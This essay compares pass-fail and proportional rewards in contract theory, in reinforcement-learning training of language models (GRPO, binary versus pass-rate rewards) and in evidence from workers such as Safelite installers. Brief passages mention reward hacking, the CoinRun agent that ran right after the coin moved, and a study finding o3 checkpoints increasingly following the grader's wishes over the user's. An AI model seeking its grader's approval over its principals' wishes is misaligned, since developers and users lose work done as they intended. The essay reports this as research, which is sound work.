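# Pass-Fail and Graded Rewards: How Each Draws Effort from Workers, Students and Language Models

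## Pass-fail pay, proportional pay and the reward that trains a model

An employer who wants more sales can pay a salesperson a fixed bonus for reaching a monthly quota, or a commission on every sale. A developer who trains a language model to write programs has a similar choice. Suppose a programming problem comes with ten unit tests, small automatic checks on whether code returns the right output. The developer can give a reward of 1 to a program that passes all ten and 0 to every other program. Or the reward can be the share of tests passed, so that a program that fails one test earns 0.9. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how to pay for effort that the employer cannot see. Researchers who train language models took up their version of the problem much later and often borrow the economists' vocabulary, but the economists' results may or may not apply to language models.

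### Paying for effort that nobody sees

In economics, the employer who sets the pay is the principal, and the salesperson whose effort the pay is meant to draw out is the agent. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. The agent picks one of several actions, each of which has a cost to him and leads to the possible outcomes with certain probabilities. The principal receives the value of the outcome but cannot see which action produced it. A slow month may mean a lazy salesperson or a bad market. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The principal therefore pays for results rather than effort, under a contract that sets a payment for each outcome in advance.

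A threshold contract pays a fixed sum if measured performance reaches a set level, and nothing extra otherwise. A linear contract pays the same amount for each further unit of measured performance. Economists often add limited liability, the rule that the agent's pay cannot fall below a floor, usually zero, so the principal cannot fine him for bad luck. Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, compares the two contracts using the example of a salesperson. Under a threshold contract, a salesperson who is far from her target at the end of a month may push sales into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus. On commission, each sale earns her the same amount however many she has made.

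An example from Dütting and colleagues shows how an agent decides, before starting, how hard to work. He can idle at no cost, work moderately at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. Idling produces nothing. Moderate work has an even chance of producing a result worth 1 or a result worth 7 to the principal, and hard work raises the chance of the better result to five in six. Suppose the contract pays him 1 for the lesser result and 3 for the better one. Moderate work then earns him 2 on average, or 1 after its cost. Hard work earns him 8/3 on average, or 2/3 after its cost, so he works moderately.

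The principal can use the same numbers to infer effort from a result. The better result is 5/3 times as probable under hard work as under moderate work, and the lesser result is only a third as probable. Economists call this ratio of probabilities the likelihood ratio, and much of the theory of when a threshold beats a proportional rate depends on it.

### How a reward trains a model

A language model first learns to write by predicting text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it based on how its attempts score. In the version that made chat assistants practical, the score came from a second model, which developers had trained on people's preferences between answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a shift in the field since then towards tasks where a fixed function can score the answer without a preference model. A verifier checks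 the answer and returns the reward. It can be a set of unit tests, a comparison with a known answer or, in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), software that checks proofs about programs. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in the training data, so the developers of the language model Mellum 2 did not need a learned scorer, which might have made the rewards too noisy to learn from.

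The training loop has four steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, gives figures for them from the training of the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

1. The current model writes several complete answers to the same problem. Each answer is a rollout. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 per question, for 32 questions at a time.
2. The verifier scores every rollout. In mathematics it looked at the final answer; for competition programming, it could run the code against prepared test cases. A separate reward of equal weight went to answers in the right format.
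3. The training program turns each score into an advantage, which is how far the rollout's reward lies above or below a baseline.
4. It then changes the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

The updated model writes the next batch of answers, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these cycles and produced about 5.3 million answers. Its average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

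The baseline matters because a raw score carries little information by itself. A reward of 0.6 is good news on a problem where the model usually earns 0.2 and bad news where it usually earns 0.9. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, in which the baseline is the average reward of the other attempts and this one at the same problem. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, the advantage is

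$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. When the verifier scores only the finished answer, every token in it (a token is a word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage, so a pointless digression in a correct solution gains probability along with the useful steps. GRPO also has two brakes. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing a rollout's probability, and the other penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

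Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define the two rewards from the opening example. If a program passes *m* of a problem's *K* tests, the binary reward is 1 when *m* = *K* and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate reward is *m*/*K*. The pass-rate reward is a graded reward, meaning one that can take values between failure and full success. Graded rewards are a form of reward shaping, the old practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner towards a goal it seldom reaches by itself.

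Take a group of four programs that pass ten, nine, three and two of the ten tests. The formula gives the following advantages.

| Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.13 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +0.85 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −1.13 |

Training with the binary reward pushes the model away from the program with nine passes exactly as hard as from the program that fails eight tests, while training with the pass-rate reward pushes the model towards the nine-pass program, including its bug. Which is better depends on whether a program that passes nine tests is really close to a correct one, and we can't tell that from the table.

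GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives this as the reason that developers often sample many more rollouts per prompt with GRPO than with other methods. *OR Else* (2026) adds that how informative the advantage is depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. In a zero-variance group, all rollouts earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. How often that happens depends on the success rate *p*, the probability that a rollout from the current model passes the check on a given problem.

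Li and colleagues also use RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out), a method similar to GRPO. It subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With binary rewards, the four programs above would get advantages of 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

### What "effort" could mean for a model

Holmström warns against taking "effort" literally, even for people. In the mathematics, the agent chooses a probability distribution over results and bears some disutility for that choice. The same mathematics applies to a lawyer, a doctor or a chief executive. For a language model, "effort" could mean at least three quantities, which need not rise or fall together.

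The closest equivalent to hours worked is the number of tokens a model spends on an answer. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) applies contract theory to an agent that chooses both which technology to use and how much effort to put in, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a token budget as an example of such an effort level. This kind of effort can be measured by the length and cost of answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although its reward covered only correctness and format. That looks like a worker putting in longer hours because the results pay. But length is an imprecise measure of effort. *OR Else* cites later work that found a bias in GRPO's objective which can itself favor longer responses, so some of the growth may come from how the update is calculated and have little to do with the difficulty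 of the problems. The comparison with a worker is also complicated by the fact that the developer pays for the tokens, unless the reward includes a penalty for using them.

A salesperson can also try new approaches to a problem, and so, in a sense, can a model whose rollouts differ. This variety matters most on hard problems. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out that most rollouts on such problems are wrong and score 0, which gives the model little guidance, so it adds rewards for exploration. The usual evidence on variety is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is fully correct. On a single problem with success rate *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that succeeds one time in ten has about an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 tries.

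Across many problems, pass@k can distinguish models that score the same on a single try. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, as does a model that solves every problem half the time. With 16 tries, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores close to 100%. Pass@k is indirect evidence of a model's range, since sixteen answers can differ in wording and share one idea, but a reward that raises pass@1 while lowering pass@16 has probably reduced that range.

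Another quantity is the amount of learning that training obtains from a problem. It describes the training process more than the model, and it has no exact counterpart in a month of sales. A model could write long, varied answers to a problem and remain unchanged if all of them fail under a binary reward. Researchers measure this learning by how many groups contain different rewards, the size and direction of the updates, and how fast the success rate climbs per training step. An experiment in which graded rewards speed up early training is evidence about learning in this sense, but it doesn't show whether the model spends more tokens on each answer.

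### Pay comes before the choice, reward after it

People who train models often talk about incentives. DeepSeek-AI, for example, wrote of DeepSeek-R1-Zero that "we simply provide it with the right incentives". *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces the idea of the reward model as a contract to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. In 2019 they explained reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, as a problem caused by incomplete contracts.

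The agent in the contract example knew the payments and worked out what each action would bring him before he chose, so the contract affected his choice before the principal paid anything. A model in training, however, writes its rollouts first; the verifier then scores them, and the training program changes the model. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* therefore argues that one should think of reinforcement learning as selection, not incentivization. Its analogy is a trainer who tells a hundred dogs to sit, then breeds those that do and kills those that don't, whereas in the familiar picture a dog learns to sit because it likes biscuits. In the essay's version, "No dog ever gets given a biscuit." The breeding analogy is slightly exaggerated, because training modifies one set of parameters and does not pick among a hundred. *Reward is not the optimization target* offers a closer image, in which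 reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

When a firm announces that a quota will replace commissions, its salespeople can change their behavior before the quota takes effect. If a developer switches a training run from the pass-rate reward to the binary one without changing the prompts, the next batch of rollouts still comes from the same distribution as it would have without the switch, because the model's behavior can change only after the update.

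As a result, several familiar features of pay do not carry over to model training. A salesperson with no hope of meeting her quota may give up, and a larger bonus may get her to try again. A model that has never passed a problem samples its next attempt from the same distribution as the last, and a larger reward for passing has no effect as long as no rollout earns it. Under GRPO, the size of the reward hardly matters even when some rollouts pass. Doubling every reward in the table leaves the advantages unchanged, since the distance from the mean and the standard deviation both double. A language model also cannot turn down the job, whereas in Holmström's model the contract must offer the agent at least what he could get elsewhere.

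Selection also favors any behavior that happened to accompany success, whether or not the trainers wanted it. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right, whereas a person paid a bonus for coins would have turned around.

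This contrast has a limit, because a language model can represent the grader and act on that representation. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats whether a model does so as something to measure, since a contract is an incentive only for an agent whose behavior can respond to it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed the preferences. The gap between the copies' coding styles showed whose wishes the model followed. As training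 went on, the gap tended to widen in the grader's favor, but it stayed near zero in comparisons between the other authorities.

So a model late in training can act somewhat like a worker who has read the contract, at least when researchers have supplied the terms. But a loop takes a model about as much work to write as a comprehension does. The coding test is therefore evidence of what a model chooses when it has a belief about its grader, but hardly any evidence of how hard it works.

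## Economic theory: when a threshold draws more effort than a proportional rate

A salesperson's results depend on her effort and on luck. In the version of the model that Holmström often uses, her sales are *x* = *e* + ε, where *e* is effort and ε is random noise. Under a threshold contract she earns a bonus *B* if *x* reaches a quota *z*, which happens when the noise is at least *z* − *e*. Let *F* be the cumulative distribution of the noise and *f* its density, the height of the bell curve at a given point. Her expected pay is then *B*[1 − *F*(*z* − *e*)], and a little more effort raises it at the rate

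$$\frac{d}{de}\,B\,[1 - F(z-e)] = B\,f(z-e)$$

Under a linear contract that pays *b* per unit sold, the same small increase in effort is worth *b*, wherever she stands.

Suppose the noise in sales is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the bonus is 1. The marginal reward for effort is then about 0.40 for a salesperson whose expected sales equal the quota, 0.24 for one who is one standard deviation short, and 0.054 for one who is two short. The curve is symmetric, so a salesperson two standard deviations above the quota has as little reason to work harder as one two below it. A commission of 0.2 per unit gives a weaker incentive than the bonus to anyone within about 1.2 standard deviations of the quota, and a stronger one to everyone else.

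How hard she works also depends on how much she dislikes effort. Suppose she dislikes effort *e* as much as losing *e*²/2 in pay, and the bonus is 3. On commission she would choose *e* = *b*, but under the bonus her effort depends on the quota the employer sets.

| Quota | Effort she chooses | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 35% |
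| 1.75 | 0.66 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

The best quota is one that the worker has an even chance of meeting. Setting it far too low reduces her effort by about a third, while setting it too high, at 2, reduces it by more than three quarters. An employer who is unsure of the right quota should therefore err on the low side.

### Pay as evidence about effort

These sums take the two contracts as given. Economists have also asked what the best contract would look like if the principal could attach any payment to any result. Holmström's answer, for an agent who dislikes risk and chooses between low effort *L* and high effort *H*, is a formula for the payment *s*(*x*) after result *x*:

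$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right]$$

Here *u*′ is the value of one more dollar to the agent, which falls as he gets richer, so the left side rises with pay. The constant λ measures how hard it is to get him to take the job, and μ measures how hard it is to get him to work. On the right side, only the likelihood ratio changes with the result. The agent therefore earns more than a flat wage after results that are more probable under high effort, and less after results that are more probable under low effort. Holmström finds this surprising, because the principal in the model already knows that the agent will work hard under the contract and has nothing left to infer from the result.

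James Mirrlees used the same logic to show that a threshold can be almost perfect. Suppose output averages 1 under high effort and 0 under low effort, with standard normal noise. An output of −3 is about 33 times as probable under low effort as under high effort. The principal can pay a flat wage and fine the agent only if output falls below a very low cutoff. The table gives the smallest fine that deters low effort and the average fine the agent pays if he works hard, both in multiples of what the extra effort costs him.

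| Cutoff | Chance of a fine if he works | Chance of a fine if he slacks | Fine needed | Average fine if he works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 50% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.024 |

The principal has to compensate the agent for the average fine, but that cost shrinks towards zero as the cutoff falls and the fine grows. In the limit, the principal does as well as if effort were visible. This works only if the principal can make the agent as miserable as necessary, so limited liability rules it out. Holmström grants that the example is "extremely unrealistic". It still explains why a crude rule can work well. Results in the tail are rare, but they are strong evidence about effort.

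In 1979 Holmström and Steven Shavell each derived a more general rule, the informativeness principle. An additional signal is worth using in a contract if and only if it gives information about the agent's action beyond what the existing signal gives. Suppose a property owner's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes. The insurer should charge a deductible for any break-in, to encourage good locks, and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the locks.

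The principle seems to count against pass-fail pay. An employer who records only whether a salesperson met her quota can't distinguish narrowly missing it from selling nothing, and that difference is usually evidence about effort. But the principle doesn't favor linear pay either. The formula produces linear pay only for particular combinations of noise and attitudes to risk, and Holmström remarks that piece rates are far too common for similar likelihood ratios to explain them all. Economists need further assumptions to explain either contract.

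### Partial credit in the three-action example

The simplest further assumptions are that the agent cares only about his average pay and that the principal cannot fine him. Dütting and colleagues show that when the agent chooses between two actions, the best contract then pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. The same holds in their three-action example, in which idling is certain to produce nothing.

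There, a contract that paid 1 for the lesser result (worth 1 to the principal) and 3 for the better one (worth 7) led the agent to work moderately. The table compares it with a contract that drops the payment for the lesser result, the cheapest linear contract that gets the agent to work at all, and the cheapest linear contract that gets him to work hard.

| Contract | Pay for lesser result | Pay for better result | His net gain, moderate work | His net gain, hard work | Principal keeps |
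|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Best result only | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A quarter of the value | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Half of the value | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When the agent is indifferent between two levels of effort, economists assume he chooses the one the principal prefers, since a tiny extra payment would be enough to persuade him. Removing the payment for the lesser result makes him work harder, although it leaves him with less after the cost of his effort. Moderate work produces the lesser result half the time and hard work only one time in six, so paying for it mostly rewards moderate work.

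The threshold's advantage over linear pay is smaller. A linear contract that pays half the value draws the same hard work, but it costs 3 on average, compared with 2.5 for the threshold. If the principal can afford only 2.5 on average, the threshold also draws more effort, because no linear contract at that cost induces hard work.

A threshold bonus and a proportional rate differ only when the principal can tell some failures from others, as with a program that passes nine tests out of ten. If a project can only succeed or fail, a payment for success is both a bonus for reaching a threshold and a fixed share of the value produced, so the two contracts are the same. This is also true when a verifier can only return right or wrong.

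### What a floor under pay does

With many possible results, limited liability alone doesn't settle the shape of the contract. *The Form of Incentive Contracts* (Poblete and Spulber, 2011) extends a 1990 result by Innes about investors and entrepreneurs. It keeps limited liability and assumes that both sides care only about their average payoffs. Like Innes, it also requires that when output rises by a dollar, the agent's pay must not fall and must rise by no more than a dollar. If pay could jump, an agent just short of the threshold might secretly borrow money to top up his results, and a principal facing a large bonus might sabotage the project to avoid paying it.

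The requirement rules out the ordinary fixed-sum bonus from the start. The principal now has to decide at which levels of output the agent's pay should rise, and Poblete and Spulber's answer depends on a quantity that they call the critical ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{f(\theta)}{1 - F(\theta)} \times \frac{\Pi_a}{\Pi_\theta}$$

Π is output, θ is the random shock, or luck, and Π_a and Π_θ are the amounts by which output rises with a little more effort and a little more luck. The first factor is the hazard rate, the chance that luck is exactly this good given that it is at least this good. It appears because a steeper pay slope at one level of output motivates the agent only if he lands near that level, but raises his pay at every level above it. The critical ratio therefore compares the added incentive from a steeper slope with the added pay.

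- If the ratio rises with luck, the best contract is debt. The principal keeps everything up to some amount *r* and the agent keeps everything beyond it, so he gets max(Π − *r*, 0).
- If it falls with luck, the best contract is a capped bonus. The agent keeps everything up to *r* and nothing more after that, so he gets min(Π, *r*).
- If it is constant, a linear contract is among the best, but so is any other that draws the same effort.

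When the result is the sum of effort and luck, the second factor is 1, so only the hazard rate matters. The hazard rate rises for uniform noise, stays constant for exponential noise and falls for the Pareto distribution, in which a few results are very large. When effort multiplies luck, as in a standard model of sharecropping, the second factor rises and a debt contract is more likely to be optimal. Poblete and Spulber's condition for debt is weaker than the usual assumption that better results are always stronger evidence of effort.

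A threshold contract pays nothing for early output, and its pay stops rising after a certain point. Debt shares the first feature, and the capped bonus shares the second. For a salesperson, debt is like a very generous commission paid only on sales beyond the quota, while the capped bonus is like an equally generous commission paid from the first sale up to a ceiling.

Jiang (2025), in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, allows pay to jump as output rises and gives an example in which a bonus leaves the principal with more than any linear contract would. Output is effort plus exponential noise, which is never negative and averages 1. Effort *e* costs the agent *e*²/2, and he will not take the job unless his pay minus that cost averages at least 1. A bonus of 1.5 for reaching an output of 1 leads him to choose an effort of 1, and the principal keeps 0.5 on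 average. The best linear contract gives him about 73% of output, so he chooses an effort of about 0.73 and the principal keeps about 0.46.

The bonus does well in this example partly because luck can only add to output, so an agent who puts in an effort of 1 is certain to reach the quota. In the normal case, even a diligent salesperson can miss. The linear contract also gives the agent most of the output that luck would have produced without him. A debt contract that gave him everything beyond the first 0.5 would do as well as the bonus, so the jump isn't essential here. Jiang mainly warns that the standard shortcut of setting the slope of the agent's expected gain to zero misses kinks. In this example, the agent stops exactly at the quota, where his expected gain has a kink, so the shortcut wrongly implies that no quota bonus can work.

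### Two wages in place of many

Other explanations for bonuses start from the agent's feelings about pay or the cost of measuring his work. Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk (2010) assume that the agent is loss averse. He compares his pay with what he expected, and a shortfall hurts him more than an equal surplus pleases him. Each additional wage level in the contract adds a possible disappointment, for which the employer has to compensate him in advance while getting little extra effort in return. The best contract then has only two wages, even when the employer can measure performance finely.

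This runs against the informativeness principle because it rests on a different assumption about the agent's psychology. Matching small differences in evidence with small differences in pay is cheap when the agent has ordinary risk aversion, but expensive when the agent dreads falling short of expectations.

*Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2018) derives a single bonus from the cost of monitoring rather than from loss aversion. The employer watches a noisy running signal whose trend is the agent's effort, pays for every moment of watching, and decides when to stop. The cheapest way to enforce a given effort is to keep watching until the evidence reaches either an upper or a lower line. Because the watching always ends at one of these two lines, the employer needs only two wages, a base wage at the lower line and the base wage plus a bonus at the upper one.

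Georgiadis and Szentes point out that in the standard model, a single bonus is best only if the likelihood ratio takes exactly two values, which is true of hardly any natural measure of output. In their model, the employer builds a measure that has this property. The result requires a sufficiently risk-averse agent. If the agent is less risk-averse, the employer can get arbitrarily close to the outcome with visible effort by paying a huge bonus very rarely. The employer must also be free to stop inspecting at any time. If the employer had to fix the length of the inspection in advance, the evidence could take any value, and the best wage would differ for each one. A threshold is therefore most natural where the principal designs the test as well as the pay.

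### A firm that trains a classifier for a client

*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a machine learning case in which the agent is a firm. A client, such as a hospital, hires the firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts patients or images into categories. The firm pays for the training examples and can secretly use fewer than it promised. The client sees only how many of *m* held-out examples the classifier gets right, and wants the most accurate classifier it can get within its budget *B*.

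In their illustration, a flat payment of *B* leads the firm to use as little data as possible. A linear contract, which pays *B* times the share of correct answers, does better. A threshold contract, which pays all of *B* if the classifier gets enough answers right, does best.

Suppose the firm can deliver a classifier with 80% accuracy, or spend more on data and deliver one with 90%, and the client has 100 test examples. Under the linear contract, the better classifier raises expected pay by 10% of *B*. Under a threshold of 86 correct answers, the better classifier passes about 93% of the time and the worse one about 8%, so expected pay rises by roughly 85% of *B*. The linear contract therefore needs a budget about eight times as large to cover the same extra cost.

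For two possible levels of effort, Saig and colleagues prove that the cheapest contract pays the full budget after every result that is more probable under high effort, and nothing after the others. The budget has to be

$$B = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{\lVert f_2 - f_1 \rVert_{TV}}$$

The numerator is the extra cost of high effort. The denominator is the total variation distance between the two distributions of results, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Their proof shows that the contract is equivalent to a statistical test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to decide which of two distributions produced an observation is to compare its likelihood under each. The principal should pay whenever that test indicates high effort. If better results are always stronger evidence of more data, this means paying for any result above a threshold.

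Saig and colleagues give a counterexample showing that this condition is not enough when there are more than two levels of effort. The result holds again if they also assume diminishing returns, meaning that the chance of passing rises more and more slowly as the firm spends more. They then tested the theory on measured learning curves, which record how accuracy grows with the number of training examples. The cheapest contract was a threshold in more than 85% of cases, and requiring a simple contract generally raised the budget by less than 1%.

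The main risk with a threshold is setting it too high. A client who does not know the learning curve can estimate it by extrapolating from a small pilot. When Saig and colleagues simulated this for image recognition, guessing too low reduced accuracy a little, but guessing even slightly too high made it collapse, because the firm's best response was to use the smallest dataset available. The table of sales quotas shows the same asymmetry, but the drop is much steeper here because a large test set leaves little noise. Low noise strengthens the incentive from a well-placed threshold, but it also means that a threshold set slightly too high gives the firm no reason to make an effort.

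### Agents who can watch their own progress

In every argument so far, the agent chooses his effort once. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) let him choose repeatedly, knowing his results so far. An example is a salesperson who holds back sales at the end of a month because he can no longer reach his quota.

The formula for marginal rewards gives an idea of what happens to her. Suppose luck is independent from day to day, and its total over a month has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the remaining luck is then 0.5 when a quarter of the month is left, and 0.25 when a sixteenth, or about two days, is left.

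| Time left | Marginal reward if on course for the quota | Marginal reward if on course to miss it by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole month | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| A quarter | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| A sixteenth | 1.60 | 0.0005 |

In the last two days of the month, a bonus of 1 gives one salesperson a very strong reason to work and her colleague almost none. A commission pays both the same rate all month.

In the simplest form of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent sells one unit or none in each period and has constant absolute risk aversion, so his attitude to a gamble does not change as he gets richer. The best contract pays a base wage plus the same amount for each sale, regardless of when it occurs, and the agent works equally hard in every period. In the continuous-time version, total output equals effort plus normally distributed noise, as in Mirrlees's example. An extreme threshold was nearly perfect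 in that example, but here the best contract is linear. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this result partly to the agent's wider choice of strategies, which lets him "undermine and exploit" complicated rules.

The model also tells the principal how steep the line should be. If *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² the variance of the noise and *c*″ the rate at which effort becomes more costly at the margin, the best share is

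$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}$$

When all three equal 1, the agent gets half of each extra unit of output. Doubling the variance reduces that share from a half to a third. Noisy measurement weakens linear incentives because the principal has to compensate the agent for the risk.

The argument is strongest when the agent can see the running total and only the total matters. It is weaker against a threshold on a single exam or one delivered classifier, because the agent learns the score only after finishing the work.

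### Agents with options the principal has not thought of

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, supposes that the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent and judges each contract by the worst that could happen. If the agent gets a third of output and a known action would leave him 400 after its cost, he will choose an action that leaves him at least 400, whatever other actions are open to him. His share of output must then be at least 400, and the principal's share is twice his, so she gets at least 800.

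A threshold contract doesn't link the two incomes in this way. In the three-action example, the contract that pays 3 for the best result gives the agent 0.5 from the actions the principal knows about. If he discovers a gamble that takes no effort and produces the result worth 7 slightly more than one time in six, and nothing otherwise, he will take it because it pays him slightly more than 0.5. The principal's average gain then falls from 3.5 to about 0.67. Under the contract that gives him half the value, he already gets 1, so he will switch to a new action only if it leaves the principal at least 1 too. Giving him about 58% raises her guarantee to 1.07, and by Carroll's theorem no single contract of any shape can guarantee more.

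The proof generalizes this reasoning. Any guarantee from a nonlinear contract comes from a linear inequality between the principal's income and the agent's. A linear contract that makes this inequality an equality pays the agent at least as much as the original after every result, so his fallback is no worse and the principal's guarantee is at least as good.

Judging a contract by its worst case is a severe standard. Few agents have a free gamble that only just satisfies them and ruins their employer, and the principal in this example gives up an average of at least 0.5 to guard against one. The theorem also depends on the principal committing to a single contract. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that whenever Carroll's best contract gives the agent a positive share, the principal can do strictly better by choosing at random between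 linear contracts.

Linear contracts are also the safest choice when the principal knows every action and the average output of each, but not how the output varies around the average. This is easiest to see when output is a single number between 0 and some maximum, because any average can then arise from a lottery between those two extremes. Under that lottery, the payments for results in between have no effect, so a straight line through the two end payments performs exactly as the original contract does. The line's performance stays the same under every other distribution with the same averages, while the original contract's may change.

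*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends this to agents with several tasks, where results have no natural pair of extremes. It also considers teams whose members are unsure of the distributions and judge their options by the worst case. If any member's contract is not linear, the only outcome under this worst-case reasoning is that nobody works. The assumption and the conclusion are both extreme, but the result shows a drawback of thresholds that the other models leave out. A cautious worker who cannot tell how likely the bonus is may not try for it.

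Dütting and colleagues show that even when a principal knows everything, the best contract can be worth up to *n* times as much to her as the best linear one, where *n* is the number of actions. If the highest expected output is *H* times the lowest, the worst ratio grows only with the logarithm of *H*, and the same is true for the spread of costs. In the worst case, expected output rises by a huge factor from each action to the next, while total surplus rises by about 1. The best linear contract then earns the principal 1, while the best contract of any kind earns her almost *n*. In the three-action example, the ratio is 3.5 to 3, or about 1.17, far below the limit of 3.

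Linear contracts are also easier to find by trial and error. A principal who sets the agent's share slightly too high loses only a little, so erring high is always the safer choice. General contracts offer no such simple rule, and learning a good one from experience can take far more rounds.

### Where the assumptions divide

Much of the disagreement depends on what the principal knows. Rosenthal (2025) studies a case between full knowledge and Carroll's deep ignorance in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*. The principal knows the actions, their costs and their average outputs, but not the agent's beliefs about the odds. In one example, low, medium and high effort cost 0, 8 and 20 and produce 40, 80 and 120 on average, and output could be anything up to 160. The best contract pays the agent 30% of output, which guarantees high effort and leaves the principal 84 on average.

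If medium effort costs the agent 5 instead of 8, the linear contract is no longer best. It must now give him 37.5% of output to guarantee high effort, which leaves the principal 75. She is guaranteed 80 if she instead pays him nothing on the first 80 units and everything beyond them. If the maximum conceivable output also rises from 160 to 250, the linear contract is best again, because an agent who barely works may now believe he has a fair chance of a large payment. So even a principal who plans for the worst will sometimes want a threshold, provided the agent cannot hope to clear it by luck.

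The best contract also depends on the principal's aim. Saig and colleagues give the client a budget and have her maximize accuracy, so unspent money has no value to her. They contrast this with concurrent work by Ananthakrishnan and co-authors on nearly the same problem, in which the client weighs accuracy against what she pays. Linear contracts are approximately optimal under that objective and a specific form of learning curve.

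Finally, the advantage of a threshold depends on how much the agents differ, which most of the models leave out because they have a single agent. A principal who knows one salesperson well can set the quota where the density of the noise is highest, but one quota cannot do this for everyone in a varied sales force. If a third of the staff are on course for the quota, a third are two standard deviations below it and a third are two above, then a bonus of 1 gives an average marginal reward of about 0.17, and a commission of 0.2 beats it. The theory therefore predicts that a bonus will work best on people near the threshold and have little effect on those far above or below it, which economists can check against records from firms and classrooms.

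## Evidence from workers and students

Many firms use both contracts at once. *Effort or timing* (Steenburgh, 2008) cites a survey in which 72% of firms paid their salespeople bonuses, 58% paid commissions and 35% paid both. Payroll records show output but not effort, so researchers, like the principal, have to infer effort from output. Output can rise under a new contract because people work harder, because better workers replace weaker ones, or because salespeople book next month's orders this month.

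### Harder work or better workers

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate of about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) used monthly records of 3,707 installers, many of whom had worked under both plans. After he adjusted for month and year, output per installer was 36% higher under the piece rate. When he compared each installer's own output under the two plans, the gain was 20%. The version published in 2000 reports the overall gain as 44% instead of 36%, mostly because it converts logarithms into exact percentages.

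A little over half of the gain came from the same people producing more, and most of the rest came from changes in staff. The most productive installers became less likely to leave relative to the others. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, nearly all of it because of turnover.

The study is relevant to thresholds because an hourly wage usually comes with a minimum standard, and a worker who keeps missing it loses the job. Because the same standard applies to everyone, in Lazear's model it is too high for the weakest worker and too low for the strongest, who has no reason to exceed it. A piece rate should therefore widen the spread of output as well as raise the average. At Safelite, the standard deviation rose from 1.41 to 1.58 windows a day.

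Safelite phased the plan in over 18 months, so Lazear could compare installers on different plans in the same month. This gives much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although the firm chose which areas went first. The gain also grew the longer installers were on the plan, so novelty is an unlikely explanation.

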